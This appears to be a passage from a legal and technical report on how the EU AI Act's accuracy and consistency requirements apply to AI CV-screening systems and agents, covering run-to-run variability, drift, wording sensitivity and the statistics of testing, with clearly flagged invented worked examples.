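The duty to stay within the assessed range has a firm basis in the Act. Article 15(1) applies throughout the system's lifecycle, and the technical documentation must demonstrate compliance, so a provider cannot wait for an authority to prove that something has changed.

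The evidence that agents actually drift out of range is thinner. Nannini and colleagues cite Rath, who studied systems made up of several language-model agents and found that their behaviour degraded in ways that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect. But Rath measured the degradation with an index made for the purpose, so at least some drift seems traceable if a provider looks for it.

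The weakest step in the argument is the one from missing records to indistinguishable drift. A provider can test for change without replaying an agent's past, by giving the agent the same 200 test applications every month and comparing the spread of the results. This may reveal a change without explaining it. "Untraceable" drift could be drift that nobody can detect or drift whose cause nobody can find, and the argument is much stronger for the first kind.

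Repeated tests are less informative for agents than for a simple scorer. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with k tools and n steps has up to kⁿ possible paths, so ten tools over five steps give 100,000. The test applications might also enter the agent's memory and change the behaviour the provider wants to measure.

Undetectable drift may not make compliance impossible. The list of breached requirements includes Article 72, even though Article 3(20) limits conformity assessment to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The argument can probably rest on those articles alone, but they require "appropriate" levels and systems that are "as resilient as possible", not perfect control. Nannini and colleagues write that providers need not solve these problems before launch, but must address them to the degree the requirements demand. They suggest saving versions of the agent's tools,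 memory and policies, and comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline. However, they add in a footnote that nobody has yet published adequate evaluation methods for drift in multi-agent systems.

On balance, the conclusion seems right for a high-risk agent whose provider cannot detect that the agent has left the assessed range, but too strong if the provider can detect a change, stop the system and investigate.

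In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion the current legal position, but the July amendments postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to December 2027. A privately used agent that comes onto the market before then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and accumulating memories may not change its design. Some of the agents that best fit the argument could therefore remain exempt for years.

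### Ordinary variability

The argument does not apply to ordinary run-to-run variability. Nannini and colleagues state that the harmonised standards do not require determinism, and they distinguish drift from normal variation within the "assessed operating envelope", the range that the provider has tested and documented. Most of the standards were still confidential drafts when they wrote, so the final wording could differ, but the statement is consistent with Article 15(1). The software firm's declared spread, including the occasional larger gap, would therefore be part of the envelope.

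A provider that has never measured the spread is in a worse position because, without an envelope, it cannot show that its scores stay inside one. A CV scorer with no memory and no tools could fail for much the same reason as a drifting agent. The scorer's remedy is far cheaper, though, since the provider only has to run the tests and record the results.

### Rules for products, applied to agents

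Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act regulates models and systems as separate objects with fairly stable risks, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its language model Claude run a small office shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These trials date from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the trials still illustrate how a good result in one setting can fail to carry over to another.

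Gardhouse and colleagues find none of the Act's measures of performance satisfactory. Accuracy requires a correct answer, and there may be none when an agent allocating scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency against fairness. Consistency usually means that accuracy or robustness varies little over time, so it has the weaknesses of both. Robustness suits agents best, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that Article 15 treats it too narrowly, focusing on technical faults and backup systems. Article 9 covers the whole lifecycle, but only for risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

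Defenders of the Act can reply that robustness under Article 15(4) "may include" backup and fail-safe plans, so a provider of agents is free, and perhaps obliged, to do more. They can also point out that a CV scorer has a narrow task and no power to act, which makes it much closer to the products the Act was written for.

Tools that an agent finds by itself are a harder case, because Article 25(4) relies on written agreements between providers and their suppliers. As Nannini and colleagues observe, no such agreement can exist with a service that the agent discovers while running. A provider could limit the agent to a fixed list of tools, which would make it easier to document but less useful.

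Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act requires too little of deployers, who decide what an agent may access. They read it as requiring providers to design oversight measures without clearly obliging deployers to carry them out. That seems too pessimistic, because Article 13(3)(d) makes those measures part of the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions.

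As an alternative to regulating systems, they mention recent laws in California and New York that place duties on the developer. Those laws cover only large developers, so a similar EU law would probably not cover the software firm in the example.

### What a deployer can check for itself

Even a deployer that follows every instruction relies on information written by others. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act expects companies to manage risks using what their suppliers disclose, but gives them few ways to demand more. A model developer could report good performance across many tasks, add some general caveats and disclose nothing else.

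*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports similar concerns from 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, including unclear responsibilities, the transfer of liability along the value chain and dependence on large providers. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, funded the research. The German AI Association, an industry body, gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have influenced who took part. The study shows that such complaints exist, but not how common they are. The July 2026 amendments addressed them for companies that become providers, but not for ordinary deployers.

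*The Article 10 verification gap*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, argues that authorities have the same problem. It says that an authority that asks for documentation of datasets receives a written declaration and has no independent technical means to verify it. This is exaggerated, because authorities can demand the datasets themselves under Article 74(12) and, in some circumstances, the source code. The employer has no such powers, so it cannot inspect the test CVs or find out how much experience the recruiters had.

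Automated checks may not help. One of Paul and Nandy's checks confirms that a summary of the model's training data exists and is machine-readable, but not that it is accurate. Most of their other checks need access to the provider's development process, so the software firm could run them but the employer could not.

Run-to-run variability is an exception, and probably the easiest of the provider's claims for an employer to test. If the contract allows it and the price per CV is reasonable, the employer only has to resubmit CVs and compare the scores. To test accuracy, it would also need its own recruiters to judge the CVs, and it has no practical way to test a claim about training data. Deployers' lack of access is therefore a serious problem, but less so for variability than for almost anything else in the provider's documents. If the scores start to vary more, however, the employer will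 see the change but won't be able to tell what caused it.

### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement turns on facts that the text of the Act cannot settle:

- How large is the variation in real systems? A spread of 3 points hardly affects a reading order, but few people would call a system appropriate if it reversed one decision in four.
- How much testing does a claim about behaviour need? A provider cannot truthfully declare a rate if it would take more runs than it can afford to establish one.
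- Can a provider or deployer tell ordinary variation from a lasting change? If they can, the argument about untraceable drift applies to far fewer systems.
- Does human oversight make up for inconsistent outputs? If recruiters rarely notice an unlucky score, the employer cannot count on them to correct it.

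## How much AI systems vary from run to run

Current language models can give the same CV noticeably different scores, though some vary far more than others. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score the same 572 CVs seven times each. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, an average run replaced about three in ten candidates on the usual top-five shortlists. Laya, a compact model that picks among fixed answers instead of writing text, gave identical results every time.

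### Random choice of words

The software picks at random among tokens, which are words or parts of words. The temperature setting, T, determines how strongly the choice is weighted towards the most likely tokens. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model in the CV-screening system assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 72 and 40% to a score of 67. At temperature 1, two runs produce different scores 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At temperature 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to 69% and 31%, so two runs differ 43% of the time. At temperature 0, the system always picks 72.

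Chance often affects the output before the system reaches the score. Many systems write out some reasoning first, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. If one run starts with the applicant's long experience and another with a missing certificate, they may produce different scores.

Temperature 0 is not always available. Ul Haq and colleagues note that the interface they used for OpenAI's models accepts a custom temperature only when the model's reasoning is switched off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports the same limitation for the reasoning models it tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A software firm that wants such a model to reason about each CV may therefore have to accept random sampling.

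### Rounding on a busy server

Outputs can differ even at temperature 0, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

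A language model computes its probabilities from very long sums. A server splits these sums among many small processors, and the split can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. A different split can change how the results are rounded. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers at temperature 0. The batch size changes with the number of people using the service, so an applicant's score could depend on how busy the server was, even though no information passes between customers' requests.

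The rounding differences are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. The two answers diverged after that word.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

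Researchers had noticed before 2025 that longer outputs vary more. Yuan and colleagues measured how much of this variation comes from hardware by running four small models without random sampling on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12 set-ups, one reasoning model gave diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. The standard deviation was nine points on a harder test, which has only 30 problems, each worth more than three points.

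*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measures how much individual outcomes can change while the average stays steady, using a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. Repeating the judging under identical conditions moved the total score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rounding differences partly to the order in which parallel processors work. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes this explanation. It repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. The cause matters in practice because engineers can write software whose sums do not depend on batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

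### Retrieved documents, tools and surroundings

Some systems look up documents before they answer. A CV screener might search for descriptions of a foreign qualification, or for earlier applicants with similar careers, and add what it finds to the prompt. If someone adds a document to the collection between two runs, the search may return different results, which changes the model's input. The recruiter, who submitted the same CV both times, sees only that the score has changed.

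Retrieved cases can influence a decision through their facts and through the decisions recorded in them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment to separate these effects. The experiment gives a model three versions of the same past cases, with all marked approved, all marked denied, or no decisions shown. A provider could run a similar test on a hiring screener that retrieves earlier applicants. If changing only the marked decisions changes the scores, an applicant's score depends partly on whom the employer hired before.

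Agents have further sources of variation, because they act in several steps and each result affects the next step. If a website changes or a database fails to respond, the agent may take a different route. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models, the newest from April and May 2026, on 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where possible.

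The paper calculates consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. On this strict measure, outcome consistency was low for all models, and the latest ones did not reliably improve on it in both sets of tasks. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

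The researchers also made a fifth of the agents' tool calls fail at first and changed the names and formats of data fields. Most models handled both well. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded, which suggests that rewording can affect results more than a technical fault.

### Repeated runs on the same CVs

The experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues most closely resembles the employer's system. The models rated each CV on seven criteria, such as skills and seniority, and ordinary software combined the ratings into a score out of 100 and a label of "fit" or "not fit". The CVs, from a public collection, covered 11 occupations. The researchers ranked the CVs within each occupation and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score.

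| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Labels that differ from the CV's usual label | Usual top-five members missing from a run's top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

JEV and Laya are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The two GPT models generate text, like the model in the example. Their shortlists changed much more than their labels because strong candidates often have similar scores, so a small change in score can push one out of the top five. Ties for fifth place also made the shortlists change more.

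These figures help to judge the software firm's invented declaration that 95% of repeat runs stay within 3 points. If scores followed a normal distribution with the same spread for every CV, 95% of repeat runs would stay within about 4 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and about 11 points with GPT-6 Luna. A gap of 5 points or more, like the one between Monday's 72 and Tuesday's 67, would occur in little more than 1% of pairs with Sol but in nearly 40% with Luna. The declaration is therefore slightly optimistic for Sol and badly wrong for Luna, although both are current models from the same developer. A system that produces a score directly, without the seven ratings, could vary more or less.

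### Inconsistency near the pass mark

The number of decisions that change from run to run also depends on where the employer sets the pass mark. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) ran 191 invented borderline applications three times each through two models from spring 2026. With GPT-5.5 and a pass mark of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, few applications scored near the mark, and only two passed on some runs and failed on others. Applying a pass mark of 0.59 to the same scores raised that number to 15. With Claude Opus 4.7, lowering the mark to 0.575 raised it from five to 14.

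They also tried a procedure in which two AI agents, one representing the employer and the other the applicant, exchanged messages before a decision. Under this procedure, 28 applications got mixed results with GPT-5.5 and 21 with Opus 4.7. It typically took eight model calls instead of one, so there was more room for random variation. But when the pass marks let through similar numbers of applicants under both procedures, the difference between the procedures was too small to rule out chance.

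In exam marking, another high-risk use under Annex III, pass or fail results can change from run to run for candidates near the pass mark. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 geometry scripts from a Belgian university entrance exam four times. The model answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each script, and ordinary software added up the points. About half the candidates got exactly the same total all four times, and 94.7% got the same pass or fail result. The other 23 candidates, who passed on some runs and failed on others, had an average mark of 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20.

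Two runs of the model differed by 0.58 points out of 40 on average, while the model and the human graders differed by about 1.9 points. For these scripts, scores depended more on whether a human or the model did the grading than on which run was used.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 comparison, reports similar results. JEV judged five times whether answers met specified criteria. On one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where it gave a probability close to 50%. In a small check, GPT-6 Luna judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71.

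So real systems seem to be inconsistent mostly about people near the pass mark. Recruiters may therefore be able to find most of the doubtful cases by reading the CVs that score close to the mark, without running every CV through the system several times.

Yes-or-no questions probably helped make the exam results repeatable, but answering them can still require judgement. The model was most consistent on equations and numerical answers, and least consistent on whether a written proof was sufficient. On one question about the proof, all four runs agreed for only 88% of scripts. Deciding whether five years in sales count as "relevant experience" is more like assessing the proof than checking an equation.

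### The cost of repeatable outputs

To make a text-generating system repeatable, its operator must control both sampling and rounding. The operator can control sampling by setting the temperature to 0 or by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Controlling rounding requires software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The model, the prompt and any retrieved documents must also stay the same.

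The main drawback of making outputs repeatable is that the system runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to a small model on one chip. The requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with a first repeatable version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, although the developers had not put much effort into optimising it.

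This solution works only when every run uses the same type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two types can still produce different results. It proposes a method called ReproFuse, which uses only operations that are rounded the same way on every chip that follows the standard. A large service that runs on several generations of chips would need something like it.

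An operator can also reduce this variation by calculating with more digits. Yuan and colleagues found that switching from the usual 16-bit numbers to 32-bit numbers cut the share of diverging answers from over 90% to 2.2%, but doubled memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. They did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters.

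A provider could avoid most of these costs by using a decision model. Laya gives exactly the same output every time it runs on the same input, and JEV nearly does. But a decision model does not write a justification, so recruiters would no longer have one beside each score.

### Whether an employer can demand it

The AI Act does not entitle the employer to repeatable outputs, so the employer would have to negotiate for them with the software firm. The firm may be unable to promise them, because batching and rounding happen on the servers of the company that developed the language model. The firm can set the temperature where the developer allows it, but it cannot control how those servers add numbers.

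The firm could instead run an open model on its own servers, which would give it control of the whole process. But according to Punzi and colleagues, recruitment systems tend to use closed models because these do better in benchmarks and companies face market pressure to use the latest technology.

An employer with enough bargaining power could ask for a clause saying that the same CV and job description will get the same score as long as the firm changes neither the model version nor the settings. The employer could check this by resubmitting CVs, but some software stores its answers and returns the stored copy when it receives an identical request. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that this undermines repeat tests. The employer would see the same score each time without learning whether a fresh run would match it, and an extra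 space in the CV might be enough to trigger a fresh run.

Storing the first score prevents recruiters from resubmitting a favourite's CV until it passes, but it also makes the score permanent for an applicant whose first run was unlucky. Averaging several runs seems a better way to reduce the effect of chance on each applicant than repeating a single run exactly.

### The same applicant in different words

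A repeatable system gives the same answer each time it reads the same CV, but it can still change its decision when someone rewords that CV. The workflow for psychology therefore separates two kinds of reliability: giving the same answer to the same text, and giving the same answer to texts that differ only in wording.

Laya's results never changed between runs, but when Ul Haq and colleagues added a single line or name indicating the applicant's sex, ethnicity or origin to a CV, between 12% and 24% of the CVs that had been in the top five dropped out. The figures were often similar across groups. For example, 17.6% dropped out when the added text said the applicant was male, and 15.7% when it said the applicant was female. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from adding any text at all rather than from a preference for one group, but an applicant could still lose an interview because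 of an extra line.

For the text-generating models, run-to-run variability can hide such effects. Adding these details removed between 3.7% and 14.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top-five CVs, less than the 18.3% that changed on an ordinary rerun. This result does not rule out a small bias.

Tests for bias therefore need a rerun on unchanged inputs for comparison. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark, reports that Claude 4 changed 9.1% of its decisions on CVs when only demographic details changed, while a very small Llama model changed 37%. Without a rerun, a reader cannot tell how much of the 9.1% is due to the demographic changes. GPT-6 Luna's labels varied by 5.6% even when the CVs were unchanged.

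Larger changes in presentation have larger effects, at least in small models. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five forms: in bullet points, in wordier text, in paragraphs, in a polished style like AI writing, and with slight garbling like that from bad text extraction. An automatic check excluded versions that changed the facts. Six small open models scored the CVs, and rewriting them changed the result of between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. The best model put the stronger candidate first 78% of the time, yet 29.6% of its comparisons changed.

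These numbers probably overstate the problem for a current commercial system. The models are small and date from around 2024, and Chen and Xiao give no figures for reruns with nothing changed. They also count a move from a tie to a narrow lead as a change, and about a fifth of their pairs are equally qualified candidates, who have no correct order. Simple keyword matching was far more stable, with only 4% to 5% of comparisons changing, but it put the stronger candidate first less than half the time, so its stability is worth little.

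The same issue arises in lending. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model rejected a loan application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same financial details in flawless English. The different decisions in a single pair could be due to chance, but a bank would want to rule out a pattern, because grammar can reveal that an applicant grew up speaking another language.

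The way a provider poses the question can also affect the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. When they asked a model to choose between two CVs, its choice depended significantly on which came first. They also mention an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and preferences based on the order of the options were about as large as the demographic effects under study. The screening system in the example avoids this problem because it scores each CV separately.

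A declared spread of 3 points between identical runs therefore leaves out variation between versions of a CV, which applicants are more likely to meet because many rewrite their CVs but few submit the same file twice. The firm could measure this variation by scoring several versions of each test CV, and declare that spread as well. The employer also has some influence over it, because it chooses the software that turns applicants' files into text. In a breakdown for one of Chen and Xiao's models, garbled layout changed 47% of comparisons, more than any other kind of rewrite.

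## How many tests a statement about behaviour needs

An employer can easily overstate what its own tests have shown. Suppose the software firm allows a pass mark of 70 and declares in its instructions that the resulting "shortlist" or "reject" verdicts match those of trained recruiters at least 90% of the time. The employer picks 200 past applications at random, has trained recruiters judge each one, and runs every CV through the system five times. The system's verdict matches the recruiters' in 92% of the 1,000 runs. These results, and the prices and group sizes below, are invented.

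A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that 92%. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of tests. The usual formula uses the standard error, which is the square root of the measured rate times one minus that rate, divided by the number of results. Here that is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or 0.86 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from about 90.3% to 93.7%. All of it lies above 90%, so the firm's claim seems confirmed.

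### Why 1,000 runs are not 1,000 results

The formula assumes independent results, but the results of five runs on one CV are not independent. A system that rejects a strong applicant because it misreads an unusual career will probably do so on most of the five runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason.

The correlation between runs on the same CV is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between CVs. A rerun is as informative as a new CV when the correlation is 0 and adds nothing when it is 1. The design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026) traces to survey sampling, is 1 plus the correlation times the number of extra runs per CV. With four extra runs per CV and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. Dividing the 1,000 results by 4.2 gives an effective sample of about 238, and the interval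 widens to about 88.6% to 95.4%.

This interval includes rates below 90%, so the test does not confirm the claim. The employer can still say that its results are consistent with the declared accuracy and that the true rate is probably above 88%.

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for some tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times each under two different prompts. The median correlation was 0.744, and intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. Agents that search the web can be less repeatable, and in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations as low as 0.30. Even at 0.30, the employer's interval would start at 89.5%. The test would confirm the claim only if the correlation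 were about 0.1 or less.

Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in an interval formula that divides by the total number of runs, although they later explain that pooling runs violates the assumption of independence. The employer can avoid it without knowing the correlation by averaging the five results for each CV and calculating the interval from the 200 averages. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does this from a table of individual results.

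The usual formula also performs poorly in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and has a centre shifted from the observed rate towards 50%. With an effective sample of 238, the Wilson interval is about 87.9% to 94.8%, which supports the claim slightly less than the usual interval does.

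All these intervals estimate how accurate the system would be on similar CVs in future. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test items themselves. If the employer only wanted to know how often the system agrees with recruiters on these 200 CVs, the interval would shrink to about 91.2% to 92.8%, because only the variation between runs would remain. The employer needs the wider intervals, though, because the declaration is useful only if it holds for future applicants.

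An interval does not correct for a bad comparison. If the firm's recruiters were more lenient than the employer's, the two agreement rates measure different things. The CVs must also be independent, so three applications from one person should count as one group. And if the employer tested only applicants it had hired, it would learn little about wrongful rejections.

### What should count as a pass

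Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how uncertainty should affect an acceptance threshold, which the Act does not specify. The employer could accept the system if the measured rate reaches 90%, or only if the whole interval lies above 90%.

Neither rule works well with this test. A system whose true rate was 89% would pass the first rule about 31% of the time. A system whose true rate was 92% would pass the second only about a quarter of the time, because it would need a measured rate of roughly 93.2%. To give that system an 80% chance of passing the second rule, the employer would need about 1,200 CVs with five runs each.

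Working out such numbers in advance is called power analysis. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for choosing the number of test items. NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members include the EU, wrote the guidance for outside evaluators who test what models can do. The guidance does not bind authorities, but a firm that ignored it would need to explain why.

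Many employers cannot collect 1,200 suitable CVs with recruiters' verdicts, but the software firm could collect them once for all its customers. An employer's smaller test is better suited to finding large departures. If the system had agreed with recruiters on only 80% of runs, even 200 CVs would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

### More CVs or more runs

Some of the uncertainty comes from which CVs happen to be in the test, and shrinks only when the employer adds CVs. The rest comes from variation between runs, and shrinks as the total number of runs grows. With a correlation of 0.8 and one run per CV, the first part is four times as large as the second. The table assumes a 92% result throughout.

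| CVs | Runs per CV | Total runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 88.2% to 95.8% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 88.6% to 95.4% |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 88.6% to 95.4% |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 89.7% to 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 90.3% to 93.7% |

Increasing the runs per CV from five to 100 barely narrows the interval, while spreading the same 1,000 runs over 1,000 CVs halves its width. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited reruns could narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model in their experiment.

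Repeating runs on each CV is more worthwhile when a CV costs more than a run, as it does here because a recruiter has to judge each one. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per item divides the run-to-run variation by the variation between items, multiplies the result by the cost of an item divided by the cost of a run, and takes the square root. If a recruiter's judgement costs €5 and a run costs 5 cents, the answer is √(0.25 × 100), or five. The employer's design was therefore a sensible way to spend its money, but it was a mistake to count the results as 1,000 independent ones.

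### What only repeated runs reveal

One run per CV can establish accuracy, but not whether the system gives the same CV the same result each time. If an applicant has probability p of making the shortlist on any one run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because the applicant can pass and then fail or fail and then pass, each with probability p(1 − p). Two runs therefore disagree 18% of the time for an applicant with a 90% chance of being shortlisted, 50% for one with a 50% chance, and about 2% for one with a 99% chance.

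The employer can calculate the average disagreement across the whole test from numbers it already has. It is twice the accuracy, times the error rate, times 1 minus the correlation, which gives 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 × 0.2, or about 2.9%. Two runs on the same CV would therefore agree about 97% of the time. If the accuracy were the same but the correlation were 0.3, two runs would disagree about 10% of the time. NIST reports a real example of such a difference, in which a set of models averaged roughly 83% accuracy on each of two groups of reasoning tasks but answered the same question more consistently in one group than in the other.

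The number of runs this takes is less clear. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three were enough for a rough estimate of the correlation across many problems, whereas Mustahsan and colleagues recommend eight to 16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more partly because they want to know the correlation to within about 0.06. For a CV screener, a few runs on many CVs should be enough to estimate average consistency.

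A few runs provide much less evidence about an individual. An applicant with a 90% chance of passing gets five identical verdicts about 59% of the time, so the test would often miss the inconsistency. Even after five passes in a row, the employer cannot rule out, at the 95% level, a 45% chance of failing the next run. The employer can report the system's average consistency but cannot tell a particular applicant that her result was stable.

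Repetition also matters when a process has to work every time. Suppose an AI agent that books interviews gets each booking right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that it gets eight in a row right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Eight attempts at the same booking can give a different result. An agent that always succeeds at 95% of bookings and always fails at the rest would get all eight attempts right for 95% of bookings.

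### A test without failures

Employers may also look for specific faults, such as the system scoring a CV against the wrong job description. If a fault occurs in a share r of independent cases, the chance of not seeing it in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a fault rate of 1%, an employer needs to test 299 cases to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

The same equation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If 300 independent cases produce no failures, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this limit. Counting repeated runs as separate cases can make the limit look too low. If the fault depends entirely on the CV, a test of 200 CVs with five runs each counts as 200 cases, so the limit after no failures is 1.5%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent cases would give.

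*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows such limits in practice. Its exam required robot skills to succeed in at least 95 of 100 trials with no safety aborts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass the zero-abort rule 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass 5% of the time. Two skills each failed with one abort, so the exam could not distinguish them. When they were tested on 300 new layouts, one had an abort rate of essentially zero and had probably been unlucky in the exam, while the other's rate was about 1%.

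### Rare but serious faults

Suppose a system discards an applicant's qualifications in one case in 1,000. At an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year, this would affect about ten people, but a test with 300 CVs would have a 74% chance of missing the fault. A test would need 2,995 CVs to have a 95% chance of detecting it. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the number rises to nearly 30,000.

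*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how much a test without failures should change someone's mind. A run of 520 test cases without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Such results become less informative as faults become rarer, which is a problem because the rarest faults are often the most serious.

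A good average does not compensate for such faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The paper also cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by sampling alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

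Kaur proposes designing tests that a faulty system is likely to fail and a sound one is likely to pass. If a faulty system would fail 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, a single pass is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary cases when checking for a fault that appears once in 1,000. These rates are illustrative, and real tests rarely separate the two so clearly. Still, an employer worried that its system mishandles career breaks would learn more from 50 CVs written with career breaks in awkward places than from 50 random ones. But it could not use the failure rate on those CVs as an estimate for ordinary applicants.

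For the rarest faults, the employer needs other safeguards, such as software that rejects incomplete text before scoring. An honest statement would give the upper limit from the test, such as "We found no such fault in 300 cases, so its rate is probably below 1%", and would not claim that the fault never occurs.

### Small groups

A test can include enough applicants overall but far too few from a particular group. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants are over 55, and the system agrees with recruiters about 18 of them on a single run. The usual formula gives an interval of about 77% to 103%, even though agreement cannot exceed 100%. If the system agreed about all 20, the formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty. The Wilson intervals are about 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20 and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

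The employer therefore cannot tell whether the system works as well for older applicants as for others. The employer would need nearly 600 CVs from each group, with one run per CV, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 87%. Running each of the 20 CVs a hundred times would not help much, because the sample would still cover only 20 people. Groups that combine characteristics, such as women over 55, are even smaller.

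The employer can pool data from several vacancies, or ask the firm for results from a larger test. It can also test pairs of CVs that differ only in a sign of age, such as a graduation date, alongside reruns of unchanged CVs. The number of pairs then does not depend on how many older people applied. This is a narrower test, since real older applicants also have longer careers.

If only small samples are available, the employer should publish the group's size and interval next to the result, because almost any system can show no significant difference when one group has only 20 members.

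### Wording for the instructions for use

The firm's declaration that its system agrees with recruiters "at least 90% of the time" leaves out most of what a customer needs to check it. Since the Act allows probabilistic thresholds, a provider could write something like this, again with invented figures:

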